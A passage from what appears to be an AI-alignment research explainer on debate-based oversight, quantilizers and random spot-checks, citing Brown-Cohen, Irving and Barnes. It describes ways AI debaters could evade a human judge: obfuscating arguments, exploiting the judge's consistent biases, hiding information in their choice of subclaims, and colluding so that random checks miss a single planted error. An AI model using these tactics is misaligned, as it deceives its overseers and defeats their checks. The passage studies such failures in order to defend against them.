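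The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without providing a way to train it, because it builds the estimator step by step using correct answers that nobody would have in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, praised the mathematics but said that the protocol didn't solve the examples she had started from. She had wanted a way to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but a protocol can always be safe by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. How much the protocol helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody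 has measured.

Irving also said that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows. That is plausible if they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning, but not if Alice is a stronger model. Another commenter pointed out that Alice both writes and picks the subclaims, so she could exploit any consistent bias in the human judge. Irving called this a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise has to assume stability and good human input.

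### Weakening the search or redirecting it

Random choice weakens a selector's search, while using an opponent changes the search's target without weakening it. Which is better depends on the failure. A quantilizer is well suited to rare adversarial questions because it limits how much more often they can come up, even if nobody knows what they look like. It does little about the weld, since it draws on the questions Hugh already asks. An opponent might find the weld, but nothing limits how far it can search, so it could also find a question that breaks the judge. Irving and colleagues rely on short statements to make this difficult, and on the other agent to point out the attempt.

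Each method can also make up for weaknesses in the other. Debate is meant to catch wrong answers, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that debaters might still hide information in their choice of subclaims, the problem the randomization game addresses. Random checks could also reveal whether two opponents have begun to cooperate. If they leave 5% of the tree's answers wrong and Hugh checks 100 at random, he has a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, but he will probably miss the error if they agree to leave only the answer about the weld wrong.
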